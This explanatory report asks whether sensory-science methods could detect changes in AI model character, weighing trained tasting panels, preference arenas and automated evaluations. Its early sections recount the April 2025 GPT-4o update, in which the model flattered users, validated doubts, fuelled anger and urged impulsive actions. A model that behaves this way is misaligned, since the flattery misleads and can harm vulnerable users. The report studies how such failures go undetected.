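# Measuring differences in character between AI models with trained panels, preference arenas and automated evaluations

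## What is a model's character, and why can benchmarks miss a change in it?

A language model is a computer program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Two such models can score the same on benchmarks, the standard tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and still behave differently. For example, one may praise a weak business plan while the other lists its faults, or refuse a borderline request that the other answers with a warning. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A model's character consists of the dispositions it keeps across many tasks, such as candour, deference or caution.

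Developers change a model's character with each new version, sometimes without meaning to. To decide whether the new version is safe to release, they need a way to describe what has changed. Food and drink makers have long had a similar problem with flavour, and sensory science, the study of how people perceive products, developed partly to solve it. Whether its methods would work on language models depends first on where a model's character comes from and what the usual tests detect.

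### How training shapes manner

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which an essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter describes as able to play almost any persona, from moral philosopher to racist online troll, with no apparent preference among them. Post-training then makes some of these personas more likely than others.

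OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a failed update to ChatGPT, describes the usual training steps. Developers first train the base model to imitate many examples of ideal responses written by people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, while others concern whether users like the answer or whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

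In this process, developers control the amount of flattery only indirectly, through which signals they include and how heavily they weight each one, so a change made for another purpose can increase or reduce it.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, its term for a disposition, which is what the system tends to do. The Animal Welfare Alignment essay's rule of thumb for telling them apart is to ask whether it would help the model to know that it was being tested. Knowing that a physics problem is an exam question does not make it easier to solve, but a model that recognises a test of honesty may answer more honestly.

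The two also have different mathematics. The standard model of test-taking, item response theory, gives the probability of success on a question as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With dispositions, too much can do as much harm as too little, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves:

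P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the disposition, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the model does well, and A rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, and both do worse on average than someone who takes the 50% chance.

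Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then measured twelve models on four dispositions, using questions easy enough that ability would not decide the answer. With no special instructions, the models differed widely in their attitude to risk. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive numbers mean aversion to risk, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, GPT-4o scored −1.34 and a small DeepSeek model scored +1.10.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks seem to depend little on a model's dispositions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. They first gave it ratings of the abilities each question demanded, then added ratings of the dispositions each question touched. They scored the predictions by AUROC, roughly the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model gets right above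 one it gets wrong. The added ratings raised AUROC by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks new to the classifier, but made no significant difference on familiar ones. The researchers rightly count the improvement on new benchmarks as a gain for measuring dispositions. But if dispositions affect benchmark scores so little, they can change considerably while the scores stay the same.

A single average can also hide differences between topics. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined conversations where people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test built mostly from other topics would have made the model look less sycophantic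 than it was with many of its users.

### Reliability and validity

Any measurement of character has to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable to the extent that repeated or independent measurements agree. A kitchen scale that shows the same weight each time you weigh the same bag of flour is reliable, even if it always reads 50 grams too high. A measurement is valid to the extent that it measures what people take it to measure. A written driving-theory exam may rank candidates very consistently and still be a poor guide to who drives well in traffic.

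Agreement on how to read a test's questions does not show that the test measures a model's disposition. Romero and colleagues had one language model write questions on 28 dispositions, each with a stored label for the range of levels, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which a given answer would be the right one. A second language model rated the same questions without seeing the labels. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the 8,374 questions, and to within one level at both ends of the range on 83.2%. This is moderate agreement about how to read the questions, but, as Romero and colleagues point out, it does not estimate the disposition of any AI system. That would require giving the questions to models and checking their scores against what they do elsewhere.

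### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer's checks missing a change in character is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

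OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer, so a model trained on it can learn to agree with users. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025) trusts thumbs-up feedback less than thumbs-down, because people click thumbs-down in frustration, but it is much less clear who regularly clicks thumbs-up, and why.

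Before a launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the new version at length to form an impression of it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Finally, in A/B tests, a small group of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

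The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests liked the new version. OpenAI did not track sycophancy in any check before deployment, although its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these concerns and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

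The A/B test probably measured what users liked quite well. The mistake was to treat their liking as evidence that the model behaved well, even though people also like flattery. In the terms above, this was a failure of validity, so a larger sample of users would not have fixed it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about unearned praise. When one jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot told them the plan had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

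The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the company went back to a release from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March release, were too sycophantic. Comparing a new version with the previous one can show which flatters more, but not whether either flatters too much.

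Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April version was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for all of these cases, and a list of cases does not prove that the chatbot caused them. Still, they make it reasonable for a safety review to check for excessive agreement.

### How much the testers' warning was worth

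Accounts differ on whether testers recognized the model's sycophancy before launch. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the version off, too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be partly true, since a worry discussed within one team may never be recorded on the form used to make a launch decision. On either account, the people deciding had an impression of the change but no measurement of it. OpenAI describes no common scale on which testers could have recorded how much more flattering the new version was than the old.

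By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The testers' unease about this one would be very informative if they had been content with the other four, but not if they had found every update slightly off. OpenAI does not report how often they raised false alarms. Companies write post-mortems about launches that went wrong, so warnings that came to nothing tend to go unrecorded. Lambert is sympathetic to the decision to release the update because odd-feeling models are common in development, it is hard to say what is off about them, and researchers can talk themselves into either view. The episode shows that trained testers can notice something that metrics can miss, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they do.

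A later, milder case suggests that a habit is easier to measure once somebody has named it. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Staff traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". From there it had spread to the model's ordinary answers. The habit had not caused any evaluation to fail. The words were simple to count once somebody knew to look for them, but overfamiliarity is much harder to count.

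After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its pre-deployment checks, give spot checks more weight, and test adherence to the Model Spec more thoroughly. It said it would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, add an optional early testing phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

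Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next major model, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good result on a similar test is less impressive than it looks. Early figures from real conversations also showed sycophancy falling, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, another concern that the 2025 checks had left out. The promise to stop a launch because experienced testers are uneasy is harder to verify. It is also harder to keep while testers have no agreed words or scale for their unease.

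Three approaches might detect changes in character that benchmarks miss. In descriptive analysis, a method from sensory science, a trained panel scores samples on an agreed list of attributes without saying which it likes. Preference arenas are websites where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes produce a ranking. In automated behavioural evaluations, software puts a model into scripted situations and another language model scores the first model's behaviour.

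## How does a trained sensory panel turn impressions into a profile?

The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had no shared words or scale for what they had noticed. A sensory panel usually starts in the same position. After training, its assessors can taste a sample separately and give it roughly the same scores. Their average scores form a profile, a list of attributes with a number for the strength of each.

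Food companies need people to profile flavours because nobody can yet calculate a flavour from chemical data. Miller, Hamilton and Lahne (2021) explain in *Sensory Descriptor Analysis of Whisky Lexicons through the Use of Deep Learning* that humans have about 350 kinds of receptor for aroma compounds and can detect many of those compounds in tiny amounts. English has no systematic and unambiguous vocabulary for flavour, so a panel has to build its own lexicon and learn to use it. This often takes weeks or months, while the scoring is usually much quicker.

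### Choosing the assessors

A panel usually has eight to twelve assessors. Heymann, King and Hopfer, in *Classical Descriptive Analysis*, recommend more when the samples differ only subtly and accept fewer when the differences are large. After more than 30 years of training panels, they believe that essentially anyone who is motivated, turns up on time and follows instructions can become a reliable assessor. They do little screening beyond what a particular study needs, such as a test for colour blindness if the panel will score colour.

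Other laboratories screen volunteers more. To form a panel on plant-based meatballs, Talens, Lago and colleagues tested volunteers from their own research centre on basic tastes, smell recognition and use of a scale (*Development of the lexicon, trained panel validation and sensory profiling*, 2024). But Heymann and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which screening seemed to make panels worse, perhaps because people lost enthusiasm during a long selection process.

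Panel trainers also find experts such as wine judges and coffee tasters frustrating to train, and often prefer people who are new to the product. Experts probably arrive with their own vocabulary and a habit of judging quality, and would have to set both aside.

### Collecting words and cutting the list

In the first session, the panel leader serves two or three samples that differ as much as possible, so that the assessors feel able to do the task. Each assessor tastes them in silence and writes down words for the differences. The assessors then read out their lists, and the leader writes every word on a board, grouping similar ones and marking those that came up more than once. This takes about an hour. The panel repeats the exercise with other samples until it has tasted the whole set.

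A panel should accept a word only if somebody could make a reference standard for it. "Green vegetable" qualifies. "Yummy" does not, because it describes what the assessor likes, and neither does "complexity", because nobody could prepare a sample of it.

From about the third session, the panel decides which words to keep. Words that nearly everyone used stay on the list, and synonyms are easy to merge. The harder decision is whether to keep a word that only a few assessors used but that seems to describe a real difference. A long list tires the assessors, but a short one may leave out something they notice. They then tend to record it under another attribute, a problem known as dumping. For example, an assessor who smells vanilla but has no line for it on the score sheet may score the sample higher for sweetness. Heymann and colleagues reduce dumping by adding a spare line labelled "Other",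 which also placates assessors whose favourite word the panel has cut.

### Fixing each word to a sample

Definitions alone don't guarantee that assessors mean the same thing by a word. On one of Heymann's red wine panels, most assessors smelled blackberry jam in a wine, but one insisted it was violets. The panel leader brought in reference samples of both, and that assessor realised he had been calling the smell of blackberry jam "violet".

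The opposite mistake, using one word for different smells, is harder to notice. Another group agreed that a sample smelled "woody". When the leader passed round a standard made of oak chips in wine, it emerged that some assessors had meant oak and others the debris on a forest floor. The panel replaced "woody" with two attributes, "oak" and "mushroom". Without the physical standard, these assessors would have kept giving similar scores to different smells.

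A panel can choose a standard by testing several candidates. When a Chardonnay panel wanted a standard for "apple", the leader prepared nine candidates from fresh fruit, tinned fruit, juice and baby food. Each assessor rated how well every candidate matched the apple smell in the wines, from 1 for an exact match to 9 for no relation. Chopped Granny Smith in wine was clearly the best match, with a median of 1.5, while chopped Red Delicious scored 5.

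Reference standards also help people who read the results later. One published study of Sauvignon blanc used the attribute "bourbon", which is confusing for a white wine unless the reader knows that the standard was hexanol, a chemical with a grassy smell. Heymann and colleagues therefore want recipes for standards to be detailed enough for a stranger to follow. They accept a verbal definition alone only as a last resort. In a study of chocolate milk with a faecal off-odour, the panel leader scraped a standard from the floor of a cow barn, but the panel smelled it once and chose to use a verbal description instead.

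### Practising and then scoring blind

The assessors next learn to recognise each standard without its label, by matching a list of attributes to standards marked with three-digit codes. They also practise scoring, so that "moderately astringent" means about the same strength to everybody. A wine writer who served on such a panel describes in Palate Press' *The Team Sport of Trained Sensory Tasting* how disorienting this was. The writer had to call a sensation "astringent" that had always been "dry", and every assessor had to give it the same intensity, whatever they privately thought.

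*Sensory analysis*, an overview from the German Agricultural Society (DLG), describes the aim of panel calibration as reducing the spread between people's ratings. It calls full quantitative calibration of people unrealistic and puts the usual training at 80 to 150 hours.

Before the real test, the panel scores some of the samples several times, and the panel leader checks statistically whether each assessor scores consistently and can tell the samples apart. Assessors who can't do both need more practice.

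During the test itself, assessors sit in separate booths, or at least out of each other's sight, and don't talk. The samples are labeled only with codes. Their order varies, because a very astringent wine can affect how the next one tastes. Some studies use a Williams Latin square, a serving order in which each sample follows every other sample equally often, so that the analyst can estimate this effect. Assessors taste about six samples in a session, or as few as three if the food burns the mouth, and most panels score every sample three times on separate occasions.

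Heymann and colleagues present results for six Cabernet Sauvignon wines and blends. Eleven assessors trained for five sessions, agreed on 12 attributes and scored each wine four times. The wines differed reliably in seven attributes, including astringency, which ranged from 2.1 to 4.2. A $6 wine had the strongest berry aroma, at 4.3, while the other five, priced from $26 to $68, scored between 2.5 and 3.3. The wines did not differ reliably in sweetness, sourness or bitterness.

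The panel's scores for alcohol can be compared with the alcohol content on the wines' labels. The score for the feel of alcohol in the mouth rose from 2.2 for the weakest wine, at 13.2% alcohol, to 3.2 for the strongest, at 15.9%. The score for the smell of alcohol followed the label less closely, with a 14.0% wine scoring higher than a 15.5% one. So even a trained panel's scores for an attribute may not track the physical quantity it is named after.

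### The three classic methods

The procedure above combines parts of three older methods. Jean Caul and co-workers developed the Flavor Profile method around 1950. Their assessors discussed each sample and agreed on a single description, using a scale without numbers. In the early 1970s, Herbert Stone, Joel Sidel and others created Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, or QDA. Its assessors agree on the words together, but then each scores alone, more than once, by marking a line. Gail Civille and others developed the Spectrum method later that decade. Its assessors learn a ready-made lexicon and a scale meant to apply across products.

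| | Flavor Profile | QDA | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | The panel | The panel | An existing lexicon |
| Scores | One agreed by the group | One from each assessor, repeated | Usually one from each assessor |
| Scale | Relative, without numbers | Relative to the samples in the study | Absolute, fixed by reference standards |

Individual scores let the analyst see disagreement that a group verdict can hide. If nine assessors find a wine mild and one persuasive colleague finds it harsh, the group may settle on "moderate" after discussion, and readers of the report will not know that they disagreed.

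Whether a panel uses a relative or an absolute scale affects what it can compare. On a relative scale, an 8 for sweetness means that a sample is sweet for this set of samples, so the score can't be compared with scores from another study. On an absolute scale, an 8 should mean the same sweetness in a juice as in a biscuit, but mild products get similar low scores. Chun, Chambers and Han (2020), in *Development of a Sensory Flavor Lexicon for Mushrooms*, used a scale running from none to extremely strong, and most of their scores were low because mushrooms are delicate. They could still find differences, but they suggest that a scale made for mushrooms would show small differences better and make studies harder to compare.

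The same choice would arise with language models. An absolute scale would let a developer compare a new version with versions from years earlier, not only with the one it replaces.

Training time varies between panels at least as much as between methods. The wine panel needed only five sessions, while the six assessors in the mushroom study had each done 120 hours of general training and more than 1,000 hours of testing. Heymann and colleagues find that learning an existing lexicon usually takes longer than building a new one. They compare the first to learning a language as an adult and the second to learning one as a child. They also report that panels trained either way produce very consistent data, so the choice may matter less than how carefully a panel carries it out.

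### A lexicon for coffee

Developing a lexicon can take a lot of work. For the brewed coffee lexicon in *Development of a "living" lexicon for descriptive sensory analysis of brewed coffee*, Chambers, Sanchez and colleagues used 105 coffees from 14 countries. The core panel at Kansas State University had only five assessors, but each had 120 hours of general training and at least 2,000 hours of experience in testing food and drink. The project added more than 50 hours of training on coffee.

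In the first phase, the panel met for 90 minutes a day over a month and tasted 13 coffees from one region of Colombia. It started with words from earlier studies, added its own and ended with 74 attributes. It left out many words from a Japanese study because they overlapped, were vague or implied that something was pleasant.

In the second phase, the panel used 45 commercial coffees and a consultant's existing lexicon to add seven attributes, including "skunky" and "papery". It added others, such as jasmine, coconut and pipe tobacco, from a further 27 speciality coffees that buyers thought might have unusual flavours. The final lexicon defined 110 attributes, nearly all with at least one reference scored from 0 to 15 in half-point steps.

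The entry for "smoky", for example, defines it as a sharp, pungent smell given off by burning wood, leaves or artificial material. The aroma references are the chemical benzyl disulfide at 3.5, wood ashes at 5.0 and a particular brand of smoked almonds at 6.0. An assessor who finds a coffee smokier than the ashes but less smoky than the almonds can score it 5.5. With several references, assessors learn how far apart two scores should be as well as what the word means.

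The panel also had to change some references. It first used almonds and hazelnuts for "nutty", but the hazelnuts often had a slightly rancid note, so it replaced them with walnuts. The mixture of almonds and walnuts is now the reference for a nutty flavour score of 7.5. If the panel had kept the hazelnuts, assessors might have learned to score slight rancidity as nuttiness.

The assessors made a more basic mistake with roasting, which they first scored on a single scale from light to dark. A dark roast has burnt and caramelised notes that a light one lacks, so the two differ in kind as well as strength. The lexicon now lists "roasted" and "dark roast" separately. Any panel can make this error when a familiar word makes two qualities seem like one scale.

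In the third phase, six assessors used the lexicon to score 20 coffees from another part of Colombia, three times each. They found only 50 of the attributes in these coffees. Although all 20 had grown in one small area, the scores still separated them, with sweet and dried-fruit coffees at one end and burnt, ashy and bitter ones at the other. Trained assessors can therefore use the lexicon to detect fine differences, but the same centre built the lexicon and trained the assessors, so the results don't show whether another laboratory would produce the same scores.

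The fourth phase was to choose a shorter list for each use, because Chambers and colleagues thought it would be "absurd" to score 110 attributes for every cup. A company might score 30 regularly and let assessors add others when they notice them, such as the blueberry note in some Ethiopian coffees. Chambers and colleagues call the lexicon "living" because they expect other people to add words for attributes their own samples lacked. Gaps are likely partly because vocabulary varies by culture. An earlier Korean lexicon for coffee had 74 terms, 16 of which its developers considered specific to Korean culture.

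### Why describing and liking are separate tasks

Sensory scientists normally use a trained panel to describe a product and ordinary consumers to say whether they like it. Trained assessors don't represent the public well, because they have learned to notice things that most buyers never do and to ignore their own preferences. A panel of ten is also too small to represent a market. Consumers know what they like but haven't agreed on the meaning of terms such as "astringent".

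Results are hard to interpret when the same scale is used for both intensity and liking. In the meatball study by Talens and colleagues, assessors first chose their favourite commercial product as the reference. Talens and colleagues describe the attribute scale in one place as running from low to high intensity, and in another as running from "I dislike it extremely" to "I like it very much". They conclude that their new recipe improved juiciness, but a reader can't be sure whether the panel found the new meatballs juicier or just liked their juiciness more.

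For twenty years, professional coffee tasters, known as cuppers, scored coffee on a form that mixed questions about strength with questions about quality. The Specialty Coffee Association, the trade's main professional body, introduced the form in 2004, and buyers and sellers wrote its single score into contracts. When the association later surveyed more than 1,500 users, about half thought the form was mainly subjective and the other half thought it was mainly objective. The association's *A System to Assess Coffee Value* (2024) attributes this split to the form's mix of questions. In a trial in 2021 and 2022, cuppers could describe coffees reliably, but their preferences fell into two distinct clusters, so a single score would have averaged two groups who wanted different coffees.

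The association therefore released separate standards in November 2024 for description and for liking, which it calls affective assessment, as Carmichael recounts in *The Coffee Value Assessment (CVA) In Action*. They replaced the 2004 form and appear as Standards 103 and 104 in the association's current guide, *The Coffee Value Assessment*. For the affective part, cuppers rate their impression of quality on a nine-point scale, based on either their own taste or that of a market they know. For the descriptive part, they rate intensity on 15-point scales and choose words from a list. The descriptive standard, the Specialty Coffee Association's *Coffee Value Assessment* (2024), states that intensity "does not imply quality or desirability".

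The same person can do both tasks. The association recommends separate tastings, but a cupper short of time or coffee may use a combined form, describing each aspect of the coffee before rating it. In pilot tests, cuppers were almost as accurate this way. Full separation may therefore matter less than describing before rating and recording the two separately, although results from experienced cuppers are weak evidence about people without their practice.

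By this classification, OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o were affective, while its testers' remarks were closer to description.

### Cheaper methods

A fully trained panel costs too much for many purposes. A simpler method is check-all-that-apply, in which assessors tick every word on a list that fits the sample. Assessors need little practice, but a tick records only that a quality is noticeable, not how strong it is. The coffee association's descriptive standard combines such lists with a few intensity scales. A taster scores the overall strength of the smell twice, once for the dry grounds and once for the brew, and ticks up to five words to cover both. A coffee with a strong fruity note and a faint chocolate note gets ticks for both, and the form does not show which was stronger unless the taster adds a comment. The standard also does not cover selecting or training tasters, so it takes much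 less work than the procedure behind the coffee lexicon.

Other methods do not use a shared list of words. In free choice profiling, which researchers have also used to describe animal behaviour, each assessor makes a personal list of words and scores all the samples on it. In flash profiling, assessors also use their own words, so they need no long negotiation about vocabulary, but they see all the samples at once and rank them on each word from weakest to strongest. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers using rapid methods still have to deal with differences in wording, but do so after collecting the data instead of before.

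The usual tool for this is generalised Procrustes analysis. Suppose one assessor scores five crackers for "toasty" and "rough", and another scores them for "burnt" and "gritty". Each assessor's scores place the crackers as five points on a map. The analysis shifts, rotates, flips and resizes the two maps as needed to bring the points for each cracker as close together as possible, then averages the maps. If the maps fit well, the assessors probably perceived similar differences, whatever they called them. The method doesn't show what a word meant to the person who used it, so an analyst has to guess that from which crackers scored high for it.

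### Consumers and a trained panel on the same crackers

Brar, Kumar and Talavera (2025) compared a rapid method with a trained panel in *Consumer Characterization of Commercial Gluten-Free Crackers Through Rapid Methods*. They asked 18 regular buyers of gluten-free crackers to arrange samples of 16 products on a sheet, with similar ones close together. This exercise, called projective mapping, helped the researchers narrow the set to ten.

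The same consumers then did a modified form of flash profiling over two days. On the first day, each wrote up to four words for a cracker's aroma, four for its flavour and three for its texture, avoiding words such as "good" and "bad". The group then discussed the words and compiled a common list. On the second day, everyone scored the ten crackers from 0 to 3 on every word in the list. The shared list and the scores make this a compromise between flash profiling and a conventional panel. Separately, five trained assessors, each with more than 1,000 hours of experience, described the same crackers and agreed on scores using a 150-point scale.

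The consumers produced 74 terms and the trained panel 44, but much of the gap comes from how the terms were counted. The consumers' list has 30 terms for aroma and 28 for flavour, and many, such as "burnt" and "cardboard", appear in both. The trained panel had 30 terms for aroma and flavour together, plus seven for appearance, which the consumers had been told to leave out. The two groups differed more clearly on texture, for which the consumers had 16 terms, counting mouthfeel, and the panel had seven.

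Each group also found things the other missed. Only the consumers named sunflower seed, and only the trained panel named coconut, though both are on the crackers' ingredient lists. The panel's vocabulary was evidently incomplete even after training.

Brar and colleagues compared the two sets of scores as a whole by calculating an RV coefficient, which measures how closely the similarities between products in one table of data match those in another. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean a closer match. The tables don't need to share any attributes. If both groups find crackers A and B alike and C very different, the coefficient will be high even if one group calls C "burnt" and the other "bitter".

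The calculation starts by subtracting the average score for each attribute. For every pair of crackers i and j, the analyst then multiplies their scores on each attribute and adds up the results. The total, s_ij, is large when the two crackers differ from the average in the same ways, and negative when they differ from it in opposite ways. The other group's scores give a matching set of totals, t_ij. The coefficient is

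RV = Σ s_ij t_ij / √(Σ s_ij² × Σ t_ij²),

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each cracker paired with itself.

For the crackers, the RV coefficient was 0.62, which Brar and colleagues call moderate similarity. For example, both groups placed the two seedy brown-rice crackers near each other. Brar and colleagues conclude that rapid methods are suitable for getting a first overview and finding words that customers understand, while a trained panel is better for detecting small differences and getting repeatable results.

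That advice is sensible, but 0.62 is weaker support for the rapid method than it looks. With few products and many attributes, RV can be fairly high even for unrelated data, and Brar and colleagues don't report the value expected by chance. They could estimate it by shuffling the names of the crackers in one table many times and recalculating RV each time. Each group also scored each cracker only once, so some of the disagreement between the consumers and the panel may be because people would have given different scores on another day.

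## How can a panel's scores be checked?

Unlike the cracker tasters, most trained panels score every sample more than once, so an analyst can check three things. Discrimination is whether the scores separate the samples. Repeatability is whether an assessor gives the same sample similar scores each time. Agreement is whether different assessors put the samples in the same order. *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives* (López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues, 2019) counts an assessor as reliable only if he or she passes all three checks.

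A panelist can easily pass one check and fail another. Someone who gives every coffee a 5 for bitterness is perfectly repeatable but does not discriminate between the coffees. Someone who confuses bitter with sour may discriminate between them and repeat the scores exactly, yet disagree with the rest of the panel.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Analysts usually make all three checks with analysis of variance, or ANOVA, a calculation that divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. For a single attribute, the model is

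score = mean + product + assessor + product×assessor + error.

The mean is the average of all the scores. The product term is how far one sample's average lies above or below that mean. The assessor term is the same difference for one person's average, and is included because some people score everything high. The product×assessor term, called the interaction, is large when assessors disagree about how the samples differ. The error is the variation left among one person's repeated scores for the same sample. The product term is used to check discrimination, the interaction to check agreement and the error to check repeatability.

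Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla score the bitterness of two products, P and Q:

| | P | Q | Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Carla | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Suppose also that they taste both products three times and repeat their scores exactly. The error is then zero, so the average gap of 2 points would look certain in a test that compared the product difference with the error. It is certain for these three people, but a food company wants to know whether Q would also taste more bitter to other trained assessors, and the next one might resemble Carla.

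For this reason Romano, Næs and Brockhoff, in *The use of analysis of variance and three-way factor analysis methods*, treat assessors as a random sample from a larger population. The analyst then has to compare the product differences with the interaction. The test statistic is

F = product mean square / interaction mean square,

where a mean square is the variation from one source divided by the number of independent comparisons behind it. Here F is 18/24, or 0.75. Chance alone would typically produce a value around 1, and with so few assessors F would have to exceed 18.5 to be statistically significant, meaning that a result this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the products did not differ. Ana, Ben and Carla could taste P and Q a hundred more times and F would still be 0.75. Only more assessors, or better agreement among them, would help.

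Romano and colleagues apply the model to nine assessors who scored seven milks on 12 attributes, three times each. The milks differed significantly on seven attributes, including yellowness, creaminess and fatty aftertaste, but not on sweetness or metallic flavour. For sweetness, neither the product term nor the interaction was significant, so the assessors probably perceived no differences. For metallic flavour, the interaction was highly significant. Individual assessors consistently found some milks more metallic than others, but they disagreed about which ones. A panel leader who saw only the average scores might drop both attributes, even though "metallic" may need only a better reference standard.

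### Different use of the scale, or a different order?

Ana and Ben agree that Q is more bitter than P and differ only in how much of the scale they use. Carla rates P as more bitter. An ordinary analysis counts both kinds of difference as interaction between assessor and product, although only Carla's disagreement casts doubt on which product is more bitter.

The mixed assessor model separates them. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* (2015) introduced it as an extension of ANOVA that uses the panel's average for each product to predict each assessor's scores. It splits the interaction for assessor i and product j into two parts:

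interaction = bᵢxⱼ + dᵢⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the product's average minus the overall mean, so it is −1 for P and +1 for Q. The coefficient bᵢ measures how much more steeply an assessor's scores rise than the panel average. When the panel average rises by 2 points, Ana's score also rises by 2, so her coefficient is 0. Ben's score rises by 6, three times as much, so his is +2. Carla's falls by 2, so hers is −2. The remainder, dᵢⱼ, is the disagreement that stretching or shrinking the scale cannot explain. The analyst tests the product differences against this remainder, so assessors like Ben no longer make a real difference harder to detect. Generalised Procrustes analysis makes a similar correction when it resizes each assessor's map.

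With only two products, however, stretching can explain any difference between two panelists' scores, because a straight line always fits two points. A third product makes a check possible. Suppose Ana gives product R a 5, halfway between P and Q. If Ben also gives it a 5, he is still only using a wider scale. If he gives it a 9, he has put R above Q, and stretching Ana's scores can't produce that order. An analyst also has to check the sign of each slope, because the model would count Carla's reversed scores as an extreme way of using the scale, when she may have misunderstood the attribute.

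Differences in scale use are common. The 2015 paper applied the model to 8,619 attributes from 369 sets of sensory data and found significant differences in scale use for 45.3% of the attributes. The share of attributes with a significant product difference rose from 60.3% under the ordinary analysis to 66.1% under the model, but the confidence limits for the size of those differences were wider in 72.6% of cases.

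*Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* describes a method meant to separate two reasons why an assessor's scores may be widely spread. An assessor who spreads out scores for every attribute probably has a general habit of using the whole scale. One who does so only for bitterness may be unusually sensitive to it. Practice with the scale might change the habit, but a panel leader would not want to train away the sensitivity.

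Correcting for differences in how assessors use the scale can also make a panel look better than it is. Smilde and Næs (2023), in *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis*, shuffled the scores that 12 assessors had given to 14 cheeses, so that any remaining difference between cheeses was due to chance. They then applied several correction methods. With some, the F values for the shuffled data did not follow the distribution that the standard test assumes, and one method raised them. The mixed assessor model could overstate the significance of product differences when some assessors were much less repeatable than others. Smilde and Næs recommend comparing a panel's F value with the values from its own shuffled data, so that every method is tested in the same way.

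### How real panels perform

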